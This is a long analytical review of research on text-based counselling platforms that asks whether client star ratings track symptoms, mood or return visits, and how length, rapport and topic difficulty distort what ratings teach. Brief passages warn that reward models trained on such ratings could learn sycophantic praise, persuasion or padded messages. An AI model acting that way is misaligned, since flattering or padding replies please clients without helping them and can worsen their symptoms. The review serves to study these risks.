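A long chat contains more of almost everything, so counts of behaviour partly measure length. Neither the published results nor the method description lists chat length as a control. An appendix reports that in chats of at least 50 messages led by experienced listeners, length correlated at 0.97 with the number of open questions, 0.86 with reflections and 0.73 with affirmations. These are not the 63,012 rated chats, and they include some extremely long ones, up to 72,774 messages, which can raise the correlations. But if clients stay longer in chats they enjoy,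 reflections and high ratings will occur together even where the reflections had no effect on the ratings.

Length is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. The model includes 16 counts, which together roughly equal the listener's total number of messages. If length alone raised ratings, one more message of any kind should improve the odds of a good rating. Yet an extra open question, introduction or personal disclosure made almost no difference, while an extra reflection did. But the counts tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to a good rating.

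### A Japanese dataset that measures shares

*Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) reduced the length problem by measuring each behaviour as a share of the counsellor's messages. The study used 6,589 text sessions from KokoroChat, a Japanese collection in which every session lasted an hour. The sessions were role-plays in which counsellors also played the clients, unlike the sessions on 7 Cups. The person playing the client scored the session on 20 items worth up to 5 points each. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each of the 306,495 counsellor messages one of 11 labels.

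The table compares the third of sessions with the highest scores and the third with the lowest. The per-session numbers are Inaba's message totals divided by the number of sessions in each group.

| Behaviour | Share of messages, top third | Share of messages, bottom third | Number per session, top third | Number per session, bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 9.9% | 6.5% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
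| Reflection | 20.4% | 18.4% | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Suggestion | 7.6% | 6.3% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Open question | 19.1% | 23.3% | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Closed question | 10.2% | 14.1% | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Counsellors in the top third wrote about 53 messages an hour, against 41 in the bottom third. They therefore asked slightly more open questions per session, even though these made up a smaller share of what they wrote. This means that open questions go with high ratings when measured by count, but with low ratings when measured by share. The odds ratio of 1.000 for open questions on 7 Cups may likewise depend on how the team measured them. Shares can also mislead because they must add up to 100%, so a counsellor who praises more will have a lower share of questions without asking any fewer.

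Inaba also trained a model to distinguish the top third of sessions from the bottom third. It measured every behaviour in standard deviations, which avoids the problem of units that makes the 7 Cups figures hard to compare. Each additional standard deviation of affirmation multiplied the odds of a session being in the top third by about 1.7, compared with only 1.1 for reflection and 0.66 for questions. These numbers exaggerate the differences somewhat because the model left out the middle third.

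Both datasets link affirmation with higher ratings, but they differ on reflection. One possible reason is that KokoroChat clients already received plenty of reflections, which made up about a fifth of messages even in the worst-rated sessions. Volunteers on 7 Cups reflect less often, so clients there may value an extra reflection more. The raters also differ, since the KokoroChat clients were played by counsellors, who weren't in distress and knew what good technique looks like.

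The link with affirmation might mean only that counsellors who praise more are also better at everything else. To test this, Inaba compared sessions held by the same counsellor. When affirmation's share of the messages was ten percentage points higher, the score was about 9 points higher out of 100. Counsellors may also congratulate clients at the end of a session that has already gone well. However, affirmation early in the session also went with higher scores, though the correlation was only 0.126. Neither check rules out the possibility that some clients are easier to work with, and both give the counsellor more to praise and give higher scores.

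The label is also broader than its name suggests. In a small test, Gemini caught every affirmation that human annotators had marked, but the annotators classed about a third of the messages it called affirmations as something else, mostly reflections, paraphrases or thanks. The label also doesn't separate praise for something the client did from generic praise. Inaba considers that distinction particularly important for AI models, because indiscriminate praise could turn into sycophancy.

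### How clients react during the session

Most of this research codes only the counsellor's behaviour. *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also codes the client's replies. It studies Xinling, a Chinese platform where professional counsellors hold free text-based sessions of about 50 minutes. Afterwards, clients rate four statements, such as whether they now see more clearly how they might change, and the ratings add up to a score from 4 to 20. This score is closer to the client's own view of their progress than to a satisfaction rating. Of 2,382 sessions, 479 had a score, and the main analysis used 419 of those.

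Negative client reactions, in this coding, include defending an old view, expressing confusion, changing the subject and being sarcastic. Clients who reacted this way more often tended to give lower scores, with a correlation of −0.208. But a small share of negative reactions seems harmless. Average scores stayed between 16.3 and 16.8 when these reactions made up less than about 5% of the client's messages, but fell to 14.2 when they made up roughly 10% or more.

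Counsellors take a risk when they challenge a client, for example by offering a new interpretation of the client's behaviour or inviting them to try something different. Li and colleagues found that clients reacted negatively to 4.8% of challenges, compared with 2.9% of supportive messages. But clients were also more likely to respond to a challenge by "extending", or developing the counsellor's idea further. Extending had the strongest positive link with the final score of any client behaviour, and defending had the strongest negative one. Challenges led to more of both, so they could raise or lower a score. The study didn't link counsellors' strategies directly to scores, so the overall effect of challenges on scores is unknown.

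The effect of a challenge also depends on how the client responded earlier in the chat. Clients who had responded well to an earlier challenge were more likely to extend than defend at the next one. Those who had already reacted badly, even to support, were more likely to defend. Two chats with the same count of every behaviour could therefore go quite differently, and neither the 7 Cups counts nor the KokoroChat shares would explain the difference.

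### Predicting ratings from transcripts

Some recent projects train AI models on highly rated sessions without first working out what made those sessions good. In *Helping the Helper*, Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2025) built CARE, a practice tool that suggests replies to 7 Cups listeners. They collected every chat that earned 5 stars in January 2021, about 20 million messages, and labelled the messages with the classifiers from the 2022 study. They then used this data to train one set of models to predict which strategy a listener should use next and another model to write the reply.

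This treats every strategy in a five-star chat as right for its moment, which Hsu and colleagues call a "strong assumption". The 2022 results give reason to doubt it. A single message barely changes the odds of a good rating, so a chat can contain several poor replies and still get five stars. CARE also did worst at reflections, one of the behaviours most closely linked to ratings. When the team asked for a reflection, the classifiers recognised the result as one only 64% of the time, compared with 95% for simple acknowledgements such as "okay".

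Other researchers train models to score whole sessions. Qi, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) found in *KokoroChat* that training open-source language models on their role-plays improved automatic evaluation of counselling dialogues. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), which translates the collection, recommends using the clients' scores to build such evaluators and to select good training data. An evaluator built this way would learn the preferences of counsellors playing clients, which may differ from those of people in real distress.

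Some studies leave out the client's rating. *PSY-STEP* (2026) has a measure called "client-reported satisfaction", but the language model GPT-4o fills in the 14 questions. *DMT-CBT* (2026) prompts a language model to read the transcript and estimate how the client would answer an alliance questionnaire. This is hard even for people who took part in the session, as the weak agreement between adolescents and their own therapists shows. Negative reactions can be especially hard to spot. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 had an F1 of 0.35 for negative reactions overall and 0.21 for defending, because clients often resist by offering another opinion instead of saying no. Newer models may do better, but a model that misses these reactions will tend to overrate the sessions that clients liked least.

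Such predictions are difficult to check when most people never leave a rating. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used transcripts to estimate satisfaction for every customer who contacted a customer-service operation. Customers who answered the survey averaged 3.62 out of 5, while the estimate for those who did not was 2.91. The researchers could check their method only against customers who had left ratings, most of whom were satisfied, so they are confident that the others were less satisfied but not about how much less. A counselling platform that tried to predict ratings for its unrated chats would have the same problem.

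## Whether highly rated sessions also improve symptoms, mood or return visits

Research on 7 Cups suggests that higher star ratings often don't come with other signs of a good session, such as the client returning to the same listener, feeling better that evening or reporting fewer symptoms a few weeks later. This matters to developers who train models on ratings in the hope that at least some of these outcomes will improve too.

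### Four measures of the same session

Wang and colleagues studied 7 Cups chats from March 2020 to March 2022. They counted a new session after five days of silence between a client and a listener, and kept only each pair's first session so that earlier sessions could not affect the result. They also dropped sessions with fewer than 20 messages. They examined four outcomes in the remaining 1,739,398 sessions.

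| Outcome | What counted | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1 to 5 stars, during the session or within five days | 261,940 sessions (15%) |
| Return to the same listener | The client later resumed the conversation | 8% of sessions |
| Return to the platform | The client later started a chat with a different listener | 90% of sessions |
| Mood | "How are you feeling right now?", 1 to 5, within 24 hours before and after | 4,839 sessions (0.3%) |

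The percentages for ratings and mood follow from the paper's own counts, although its text prints 13.09% and 0.8%.

To see how far the outcomes agreed, the team calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The calculation takes every possible pair of sessions and counts how often the session that did better on one outcome also did better on the other:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (number of pairs, adjusted for ties).

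The average absolute correlation was 0.04. The highest correlation was 0.11, between rating and return to the same listener. Ratings correlated slightly negatively with return to the platform (−0.05).

This weakness arises partly because a rare outcome can't correlate strongly with a common one. If 79% of sessions get a good rating, the share that Shah and colleagues found, and 8% lead to a return to the same listener, the correlation would be only 0.15 even if every returning client had given a good rating. The correlation of 0.11 is therefore stronger than it looks. This limit doesn't explain the result for return to the platform. With a return after 90% of sessions, the correlation with good ratings could have reached about 0.65, but it was below zero.

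### Who leaves a rating

The ratings form a J-shaped distribution, with a small bar at one star, little in the middle and a very tall bar at five. A common explanation is that people with a middling experience don't bother to leave a rating. If that is true of 7 Cups, lukewarm opinions were more common in the 85% of sessions that clients didn't rate than the ratings suggest.

Wang and colleagues tried to allow for the missing ratings with a method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. It has two stages. The first estimates how likely each client was to leave a rating at all:

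P(client leaves a rating) = Φ(z), where z = a0 + a1 × past conversations + a2 × age + …

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. The second stage predicts the rating itself, with one extra term:

rating = b0 + b1 × total words + … + c × λ, where λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

and φ is the height of the bell curve at z. The extra term λ is larger for clients who were unlikely to rate. It is 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance of leaving a rating and 1.55 for someone with a 15% chance. A client who rates despite a low chance probably had some unusual reason to, such as delight or anger. If the reason is usually delight, these clients' ratings will be too high, c will come out positive, and the model can separate that excess from the effect of the session.

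The correction assumes that the unexplained part of a rating follows a bell curve, which is unlikely when ratings are J-shaped. It is also most reliable when some factor affects whether clients rate but not what rating they give, such as a reminder that the platform sends at random. The paper doesn't identify such a factor, and its tables list the client's and listener's history in both stages.

The team also ran a different model on about 126,000 sessions whose clients had rated someone before, which let them control for each client's rating habits. Each conversation feature's association with ratings kept the same direction, which suggests that these directions don't depend on the choice of model. But all of those clients had left ratings, so the analysis can't show what clients who never rated thought. In the first stage of the Heckman model, clients with more past conversations were less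 likely to rate, so the ratings overrepresent newcomers.

The team had too few answers about mood to attempt a correction, so the mood results describe only the clients who answered the question both shortly before and shortly after a session.

### Long sessions and clients who leave

The same feature of a session can predict a good result on one outcome and a bad one on another. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate model for each outcome, controlling for the topic and for both people's age and history on the platform.

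| Feature of the session | Rating | Return to the same listener | Return to the platform | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words in total | Higher | More likely | Less likely | Better |
| Client writes a larger share of the words | Lower | Less likely | Less likely | Better |
| Client discloses more | Higher | Less likely | Less likely | No clear link |
| Listener discloses more | Higher | More likely | Less likely | No clear link |
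| Listener replies more slowly | Higher | More likely | No clear link | No clear link |
| Closer match in writing style | Higher | Less likely | Less likely | No clear link |

Session length, measured in total words, had the largest coefficients for ratings and for both kinds of return. Sessions one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) were rated about a quarter of a star higher. The same difference in length was associated with about a 15% chance of returning to the same listener, compared with an average of 8%, and about an 88% chance of returning to the platform, compared with an average of 90%.

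Wang and colleagues suggest that some clients leave because they got the help they wanted. Someone who opens a chat after an argument with a parent may need only one good conversation and have no reason to look for another listener. The team compares 7 Cups to single-session therapy, in which the therapist tries to make the first meeting useful enough that the client doesn't need another. On this view, a client who rates a session highly and doesn't return could have had the best possible outcome.

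This explanation is plausible, but the study has no data on why anyone left. A simpler explanation is that the study counts a return to the platform only when a client chats with a *different* listener. A client who goes back to the same listener every week and tries no one else counts as not having returned. Longer sessions would then reduce returns to the platform partly because they help clients find a listener to stay with.

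The 90% figure also counts sessions rather than people. The 583,842 clients averaged about three sessions each in the final data, but someone who tries a dozen listeners contributes a dozen sessions, nearly all followed by a return visit. Return visits are a poor check on whether ratings reflect benefit, because satisfied and disappointed clients may both stop coming.

Ratings and mood conflict most directly on the share of words written by the client. When clients wrote a larger share, they gave lower ratings but reported better moods afterwards. Wang and colleagues speculate that chatting with someone may lift a person's mood regardless of the listener's skill. Clients who write most of the words may also feel that the listener made little effort, and give a lower rating as a result. The finding is tentative because there were only 4,839 mood reports, but a reward model trained on the ratings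 would favour listeners who write more.

Studies appear to disagree on whether listeners should keep to the client's topic. Wang and colleagues report that "topic matching" went with lower ratings, and they take this to mean that good listeners steer the conversation. Saha and Sharma (2020), in *Causal Factors of Effective Psychosocial Outcomes in Online Mental Health Communities*, studied 38,977 people on TalkLife, a peer support forum, and compared the replies received by those who improved most and least. Replies to the most improved people kept more closely to their topics and adapted more to their language, while the number and speed of replies made no significant difference.

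The two results may not conflict. Wang and colleagues describe their score as the distance between the client's topics and the listener's, so a high score would mean a poor match. Unless they reversed the scale without mentioning it, their result means that clients prefer listeners who stay on topic. Also, Saha and Sharma judged improvement from people's posts, including their emotional words and how often they took part, so their outcome is neither a client rating nor a symptom questionnaire.

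### Depression and anxiety after a chat

In *What Makes Digital Support Effective?*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured symptoms with the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, questionnaires that clients can fill in whether or not they chat with anyone. They don't name the platform, but they say Shah and colleagues' classifiers were trained on messages from the same one, which makes it 7 Cups. They treated the time between two consecutive questionnaires as one period, and compared periods with at least one chat to periods with none.

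The team considered it unethical to withhold support from people at random, so they used propensity score matching instead of an experiment. They used each client's age, starting symptoms, earlier chats, time since registration and number of active days to estimate the probability that the client would chat during a given period. They then paired each client who chatted with one who didn't but had nearly the same probability. Paired clients can still differ, since an older newcomer and a younger regular might have the same probability, but the two groups should be similar on average.

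Matching produced 43,249 pairs for depression and 26,224 for anxiety. In the depression data, clients who chatted averaged 13.3 earlier chats before matching and 3.5 after, because many of the heaviest users had no counterpart and were excluded. The average for clients who didn't chat rose from 2.6 to 4.4. The results therefore mostly concern people who had used the platform lightly.

Clients who chatted ended up 0.126 points lower on the PHQ-2 and 0.036 points lower on the GAD-2, both of which run from 0 to 6. Yang and colleagues report these gains as 1.6% for depression and 0.6% for anxiety, although 0.126 is 2.1% of a six-point range. The average gains would be about this size if chatting lowered the depression score of one client in eight by one point, and the anxiety score of one in 28, with no effect on the rest. The gains were larger among clients who started with above-average symptoms,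 at about 0.28 points for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

Gains this small could come from differences that the matching missed. The study had no data on clients' outside therapy, medication or life events. People who seek out a chat may be unusually determined to get better, which would exaggerate the benefit, or may have just had a bad week, which would hide some of it. Fewer than 5% of the platform's clients filled in the PHQ-2 twice, and they may not resemble the rest.

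### Behaviours that please clients and behaviours that go with fewer symptoms

Yang and colleagues didn't analyse star ratings, so their study can't show directly whether highly rated chats led to more improvement. But they labelled listeners' messages with the classifiers Shah and colleagues had used, so the two studies can be compared indirectly. In the table, the rating column comes from Shah and colleagues and the symptom columns from Yang and colleagues. Each number is the change in points when a client received one standard deviation more of the behaviour. In the symptom columns, a minus sign means fewer symptoms.

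| Listener's behaviour | Rating | Depression (PHQ-2) | Anxiety (GAD-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Higher | Better (−0.022) | No clear link |
| Affirmation | Higher | No clear link | No clear link |
| Persuasion with permission | Higher | Worse (+0.022) | Worse (+0.033) |
| Emphasising autonomy | No clear link | Better (−0.020) | No clear link |
| Questions | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
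| Giving information | No clear link | Worse (+0.019) | No clear link |
| Seeking collaboration | No clear link | Worse (+0.016) | No clear link |

Reflection is the only technique linked to both higher ratings and fewer symptoms, and the symptom link holds only for depression. Affirmation had one of the clearest links with ratings on 7 Cups and in the Japanese role-plays, but it has no detectable link with symptoms. Clients who received more persuasion gave higher ratings but later reported more depression and anxiety.

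Yang and colleagues also labelled "emotional reactions", messages of warmth or concern such as "I'm so sorry that you experienced this". More of these messages were associated with worse depression (+0.028) and anxiety (+0.048) scores, the largest associations of any listener behaviour. The most similar category in Shah and colleagues' study, support, had no clear association with ratings.

All of these estimates are tiny. The expected gain from one standard deviation more reflection is about 0.02 points on a client's questionnaire. The team tested ten behaviours against two scales, so about one of the 20 tests should look significant by chance even if none of the behaviours matters. The results for emotional reactions and the link between persuasion and anxiety are the least likely to be due to chance. The results for reflection, autonomy, information and collaboration are less certain,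 and the classifiers for information and collaboration were among the least accurate.

A bigger problem is that clients influence what listeners do. Yang and colleagues warn that people who describe worse problems probably draw out more sympathy and more attempts to help. Suppose a client's partner has just moved out, and the listener sympathizes and offers advice. Two weeks later the client is more depressed because of the breakup, but in the data, worse symptoms follow sympathy and advice. The model controls for the client's starting score and for negative language in the chat, but neither fully captures how bad things are about to get.

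The paper's abstract became more cautious for this or a similar reason. An earlier version (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) described behaviours such as persuading as "actually harmful". The published abstract says only that they are associated with worsening symptoms, although the discussion still calls them harmful in places.

The mismatch between ratings and outcomes matters for training even if persuasion harms nobody. A reward model trained on the ratings would learn to favour persuasion, and the ratings would not show whether the advice was making people worse. The same applies to CARE, the practice tool that Hsu and colleagues trained on five-star chats.

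Changing what counsellors do would be a better test than observing what they already do. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training Counselors in Motivational Interviewing?* comes close by comparing chats by counsellors trained in that method with chats under usual practice, though without random assignment. Clients' scores on every suicide risk factor improved over the course of a chat, but by about the same amount in both conditions. The counsellors may already have been using many of the techniques, so the result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. It does suggest that small changes in technique are hard to detect in outcomes, which fits the tiny coefficients from 7 Cups.

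Yang and colleagues suggest another reason the techniques seem to matter so little. People may benefit mainly from putting their troubles into words for someone, with the listener's exact replies mattering less. That would also fit the finding that clients who did more of the talking had better moods.

### An experiment with two kinds of chat

In *Suddenly, we got to become therapists for each other*, a small field experiment, O'Leary, Schueller and colleagues (2018) changed the form of the conversation so that both partners gave and received support, unlike on 7 Cups. They recruited 40 people who wanted relief from troubling emotions, most of whom reported a mental illness, and paired them up for eight scheduled chats over two weeks.

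Half the participants had unguided chats and were told only to have a supportive conversation about their concerns. The other half followed a six-step template based on problem-solving and cognitive behavioural therapy. The steps ran from naming a concern and the thoughts and feelings around it to suggesting something the partner could try and choosing a strategy. At most steps, each person also had to reflect back what the other had written.

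Participants described the two kinds of chat very differently. O'Leary and colleagues coded participants' comments after each session as "deep" if they mentioned insight or accomplishment and "smooth" if they described something pleasant and easy.

| | Guided chats | Unguided chats |
|---|---|---|
| Comments coded as deep | 22.8% | 8.3% |
| Comments coded as smooth | 5.1% | 37.5% |
| Mentioned a solution to a problem | 18.4% | 3.5% |
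| Disliked being responsible for the chat or the partner | 10.3% | 28.5% |
| Reported unwanted thoughts | 8.8% | 4.9% |

Anxiety and depression scores, however, did not differ significantly between guided and unguided chats. Across all participants, average anxiety fell from 8.63 to 6.45 on the seven-question GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21. Average depression fell from 9.25 to 8.00 on the nine-question PHQ-9, a change that was not statistically significant. One woman said that unguided chats made it easy to avoid what was bothering her, but her anxiety score fell by seven points.

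With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in symptoms. It also had no group without chats, so some or all of the fall in anxiety might have happened anyway, especially if people signed up when they were feeling unusually bad. Participants wrote comments instead of giving star ratings. The experiment does show that people can have very different impressions of two kinds of chat without an equally obvious difference in symptoms. A "smooth" chat might well get more stars than a "deep" one, but the experiment doesn't show which helps more.

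### Crisis calls scored by monitors

Researchers have also studied crisis lines by listening to calls and checking whether counsellors did what they were supposed to. These are phone calls, often with suicidal people, so the results don't transfer directly to text chats about everyday problems.

Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, reports interviews with suicidal people who had called the main US crisis line. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

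The study also provides some of the best evidence in favour of client ratings. According to Psychiatric News (2025), about 59% of callers had had no thoughts of killing themselves since the call, and those who rated their counsellor's behaviour more favourably were less likely to have had such thoughts again. Suicidal thoughts after the call are an important outcome, but callers reported them in the same interview in which they rated the counsellor, so feeling better may have led them to remember the counsellor more favourably.

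Monitors found much more variation. For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), they listened silently to 2,611 calls at 14 US centres and rated what the counsellors did. The quality of help varied greatly from centre to centre. *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* (2017), a smaller Californian study of 241 calls monitored live at ten hotlines, reports that the hotlines also differed considerably in how consistently counsellors asked about current suicide risk and past attempts.

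Counsellors often skip asking about suicide, a basic safety step. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* cites earlier research, some of it using silent monitoring, in which counsellors assessed suicide risk in only 50% to 60% of cases even though their services required it. In the paper's own survey of counsellors at a service without that requirement, 26% said they never asked concrete questions about suicide risk, or asked only if the caller brought it up.

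Counsellors' responses to immediate danger also vary. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) cites an evaluation of eight centres in which counsellors started an emergency rescue in 37.9% of cases where the caller had just done something to kill themselves. Not starting a rescue in the other cases wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some callers may already have been safe or had help on the way. But a supervisor couldn't identify any mistakes from callers' reports that the conversation helped.

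The monitors and Gould's interviewers studied different calls in different years, so their findings don't prove that callers praised the same calls that monitors criticised. Still, if 98% of callers give the same answer, it can't distinguish well between centres whose quality varies greatly. Callers also have no particular reason to know that the counsellor should have asked about suicide, and might be relieved that the subject didn't come up.

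Some services measure suicidality during the call, which includes people who would never answer a later survey. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) reports that 1,085 suicidal callers became significantly less suicidal from the start to the end of their calls. Only 380 of them (35%) took part in a follow-up within three weeks. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines. All nine reported a reduction in suicidal distress, but they measured it so differently that it is hard to compare services.

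Client ratings therefore leave several things out, even when every client who rates is honest:

- Suicide risk that the counsellor missed, unless the client happens to know that it was a mistake.
- Most people who left early. Wang and colleagues began with more than four million first sessions and dropped over half of them for having fewer than 20 messages. In many of the shortest, the client stopped answering after the greetings. Some clients did leave bad ratings because the listener replied too slowly or too quickly, and these dropped out of the analysis as well.
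- Clients who stayed but didn't rate. The ratings that Wang and colleagues analysed cover less than 7% of the first sessions they started with.
- Some of the people in the greatest danger, whom Crisis Text Line's survey leaves out.
- Symptoms that change after the client has given the rating, including any harm from advice that seemed helpful at the time.

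## How rapport, session length and topic difficulty distort what ratings teach

Counsellors mostly ask about suicide when a client seems to be at risk, and clients at risk may leave a chat unhappy whatever the counsellor does. The ratings can therefore make a useful question look like a mistake. Topic difficulty is a confounder here, a factor that affects both the counsellor's behaviour and the rating and so creates or hides a link between them. Session length and rapport also distort ratings, but in different ways, and a correction that suits difficulty can do damage when applied to them.

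### A useful question that seems to lower ratings

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can get. A service handles 1,000 easy chats and 1,000 hard ones. When counsellors don't ask about the client's safety, clients give a good rating to 90% of the easy chats and 70% of the hard ones. Asking raises both rates by five percentage points. Counsellors ask in 10% of easy chats and 60% of hard ones.

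| | Good ratings when the counsellor asked | Good ratings when the counsellor didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Easy chats | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard chats | 450 of 600 (75%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| All chats | 545 of 700 (77.9%) | 1,090 of 1,300 (83.8%) |

Clients give better ratings when counsellors ask, in both hard and easier chats, yet asking appears to lower ratings by six points when an analyst pools the two. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because hard chats get lower ratings and make up 86% of the chats in which counsellors asked, but only 31% of the others.

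The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the error. Suppose that

chance of a good rating = a + b × asked + c × hard,

where "asked" and "hard" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. An analyst who leaves "hard" out of the calculation gets

apparent effect of asking = b + c × d,

where d is the share of hard chats among those with the question, minus the share among those without it. Here b is 5 points, c is −20 points and d is 0.857 − 0.308 = 0.549. The apparent effect is therefore 5 − 11 = −6 points.

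The formula also shows which behaviours the ratings undervalue and which they overvalue. Behaviours such as asking about safety or suggesting professional help are more common in hard chats, so d is positive. Since c is negative, the product is negative and the ratings undervalue them. Jokes and congratulations are more common in easy chats, so d is negative, the product is positive and the ratings overvalue them. If counsellors behaved the same way in every chat, d would be 0 and there would be no distortion, however harshly clients with hard problems rated them.

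Unlike the analyst, a reward model trained on these ratings has access to the conversation, so it can often tell a hard chat from an easy one. But clients don't write down everything that makes a chat hard. Suppose the model classifies 80% of hard chats and 80% of easy chats correctly. Asking the question then appears to lower ratings by 1.4 points among the chats classified as hard and by 5 points among those classified as easy. Some hard chats are still misclassified as easy, and counsellors ask the question most often in hard chats, so the model would still learn to treat the question as harmful.

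### Comparing counsellors who get the same clients

Zhang and colleagues studied this problem using chats from Crisis Text Line. They wanted to know whether a client would have given a better rating if the platform had assigned the chat to a counsellor with different habits. They analysed the first 80 chats of each of the 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least that many. Clients rated 29% of the chats, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The team also recorded how each chat ended, and about 72% ended at a point that suited both people rather than because the client had stopped replying.

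Counsellors choose their shifts, and chats differ by shift. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of morning chats and 22% of afternoon chats. Between midnight and 6 am, 75% of chats closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and 6 pm. A counsellor who works nights could therefore look better at closing chats than an equally skilled colleague who works afternoons.

For two counsellors, Jo and Kim, the difference in their ratings has two parts:

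The difference between two counsellors' satisfaction rates depends on their clients as well as on the counsellors themselves. Suppose Jo and Kim see different clients. Jo's rate minus Kim's is the sum of two parts. The first is Jo's rate minus the rate Kim would get with Jo's clients, which compares the two counsellors on the same clients. The second is the rate Kim would get with Jo's clients minus the rate Kim gets with her own, which is due to the difference in clients.

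The first bracket is the difference due to the counsellors, and the second is the difference due to their clients. If Jo gets good ratings in 90% of chats and Kim in 84%, but Kim would have got 88% with Jo's clients, then Jo deserves credit for only two of the six percentage points. Nobody can observe how Kim would have done with Jo's clients, so Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors only within the same shift, meaning the same three-month period, day of the week and six-hour block. Clients are assigned randomly within a shift, so both counsellors should get the same mix on average, and the second bracket should average out to zero.

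Counsellors also react to clients, and comparing within shifts doesn't correct for this. They say "you're welcome" after a client thanks them, and a client who says thank you is likely to leave a good rating. An analyst who measured both the behaviour and the rating in the same chat might decide that counsellors should say "you're welcome" more often. The team therefore measured each counsellor's habits in their even-numbered chats and their outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. A grateful client in chat 6 can't affect the rating in chat 7, so a link between the two sets has to come from something about the counsellor. The method would fail if the same clients kept returning to the same counsellor, but Crisis Text Line doesn't deliberately arrange that.

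Counsellors wrote more positively in chats that clients rated well, but this link came largely from the circumstances of the chat. Clients who are easier to help probably give a counsellor more to be positive about. Zhang and colleagues conclude that platforms shouldn't expect to raise ratings by giving more chats to upbeat counsellors.

Chats that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages and the others 20.0. This gap is almost true by definition, since a chat that a client abandons is cut short. When the team measured length and closure in separate chats, most of the link disappeared, and within shifts it was no longer statistically significant. This result does not show whether longer chats earn better ratings.

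Noise alone is unlikely to explain why the link between positive tone and ratings weakened. Splitting the data leaves fewer chats for each measurement, and the extra noise would somewhat weaken any link, including a real one. But under the same procedure, ratings remained more strongly linked to writing longer messages and echoing the client's words.

### How little a counsellor's past ratings predict

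The team then tried to predict which of two counsellors in the same shift would get better ratings over their next 40 chats. A model using only a few simple habits from each counsellor's first 40 chats was right 56.6% of the time. A model using only their past ratings was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Past ratings do poorly at least partly because there are few of them. At a response rate of 29%, 40 chats yield about 12 ratings. If a counsellor's true rate is 87%, the rate calculated from 12 ratings will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Habits are easier to measure because every chat provides data on them, whether or not the client answers the survey.

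The outcome the models had to predict was also noisy. If two counsellors had true rates of 92% and 82%, and each had three rated chats in a shift, someone who knew both rates would correctly predict which one got the better ratings in that shift only about 74% of the time, leaving out ties. The figures of 53.1% and 56.6% therefore show that it takes many ratings to find out who is better, not that counsellors are all about equally good. A platform that ranked its volunteers on a dozen ratings each would make a lot of mistakes.

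Zhang and colleagues also simulated giving all of a shift's chats to the quarter of counsellors whose habits looked most promising. The simulated ratings were higher than the real ones in 74% of the 55 shifts they could test. Choosing counsellors by their past ratings instead brought no significant improvement. Nobody carried out the reallocation, and the simulation assumes that the chosen counsellors could take on the extra chats without doing them less well.

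The random assignment also has exceptions, since the platform gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thinking and experienced counsellors can take several chats at once. More importantly for training AI models, choosing a counsellor who writes long messages differs from telling a counsellor to write longer ones. Long messages may be a sign of eloquence, in which case padding every message would bring none of the benefit. A reward model that has learned to favour long messages can't distinguish eloquence from padding unless something else in its training data separates them.

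### Difficulty as clients feel it and as counsellors record it

Topic difficulty is the clearest confounder of the three, because much of it is determined before the counsellor writes anything. Correcting for it requires measuring it, and the most convenient measures are poor.

Gould and colleagues had survey answers from 85,877 Crisis Text Line clients about themselves, along with counsellors' records of the chats. Clients whose answers suggested depression had 0.70 times the odds of finding the conversation helpful. From the overall rate of 86.5%, that corresponds to a drop to about 82%. Clients who felt isolated had similarly reduced odds (0.73), while anxiety made no clear difference. The counsellor's topic label barely predicted whether clients found the chat helpful. The odds ratio was 1.02 for chats labelled "depression", and the labels for eating problems and substance use were just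 as uninformative. Clients who had discussed physical abuse were slightly more likely to find the chat helpful (1.26).

The model included all these factors at once, so the result for the label applies to clients with similar symptoms. Still, it suggests that a company can't correct for difficulty by sorting conversations into topics, because two people can both talk about depression when one is recovering and the other can't get out of bed.

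Topic also had little association with ratings on 7 Cups. Wang and colleagues controlled for 18 topics identified from the words in the chat. None shifted the rating by more than about 0.07 stars per standard deviation, compared with about 0.26 stars for the total number of words. More talk of suicide even went with slightly higher ratings (0.05 stars). But 7 Cups listeners choose which requests to accept, so those who take on suicidal clients may be the ones who are good with them, which would hide the difficulty. The shift method can't correct for this, because no recorded variable explains which listeners accepted which clients.

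Crisis Text Line counsellors record a client's suicide risk on a four-step ladder: thoughts of suicide, a plan, access to the means, and an intention to act within 24 hours. Compared with clients who had no recorded suicidal thoughts, those whose highest step was a plan had 0.74 times the odds of finding the chat helpful. Oddly, the odds ratios for the two higher steps were closer to 1, at 0.90 for access to the means and 0.83 for an intention to act, though the second was not statistically significant.

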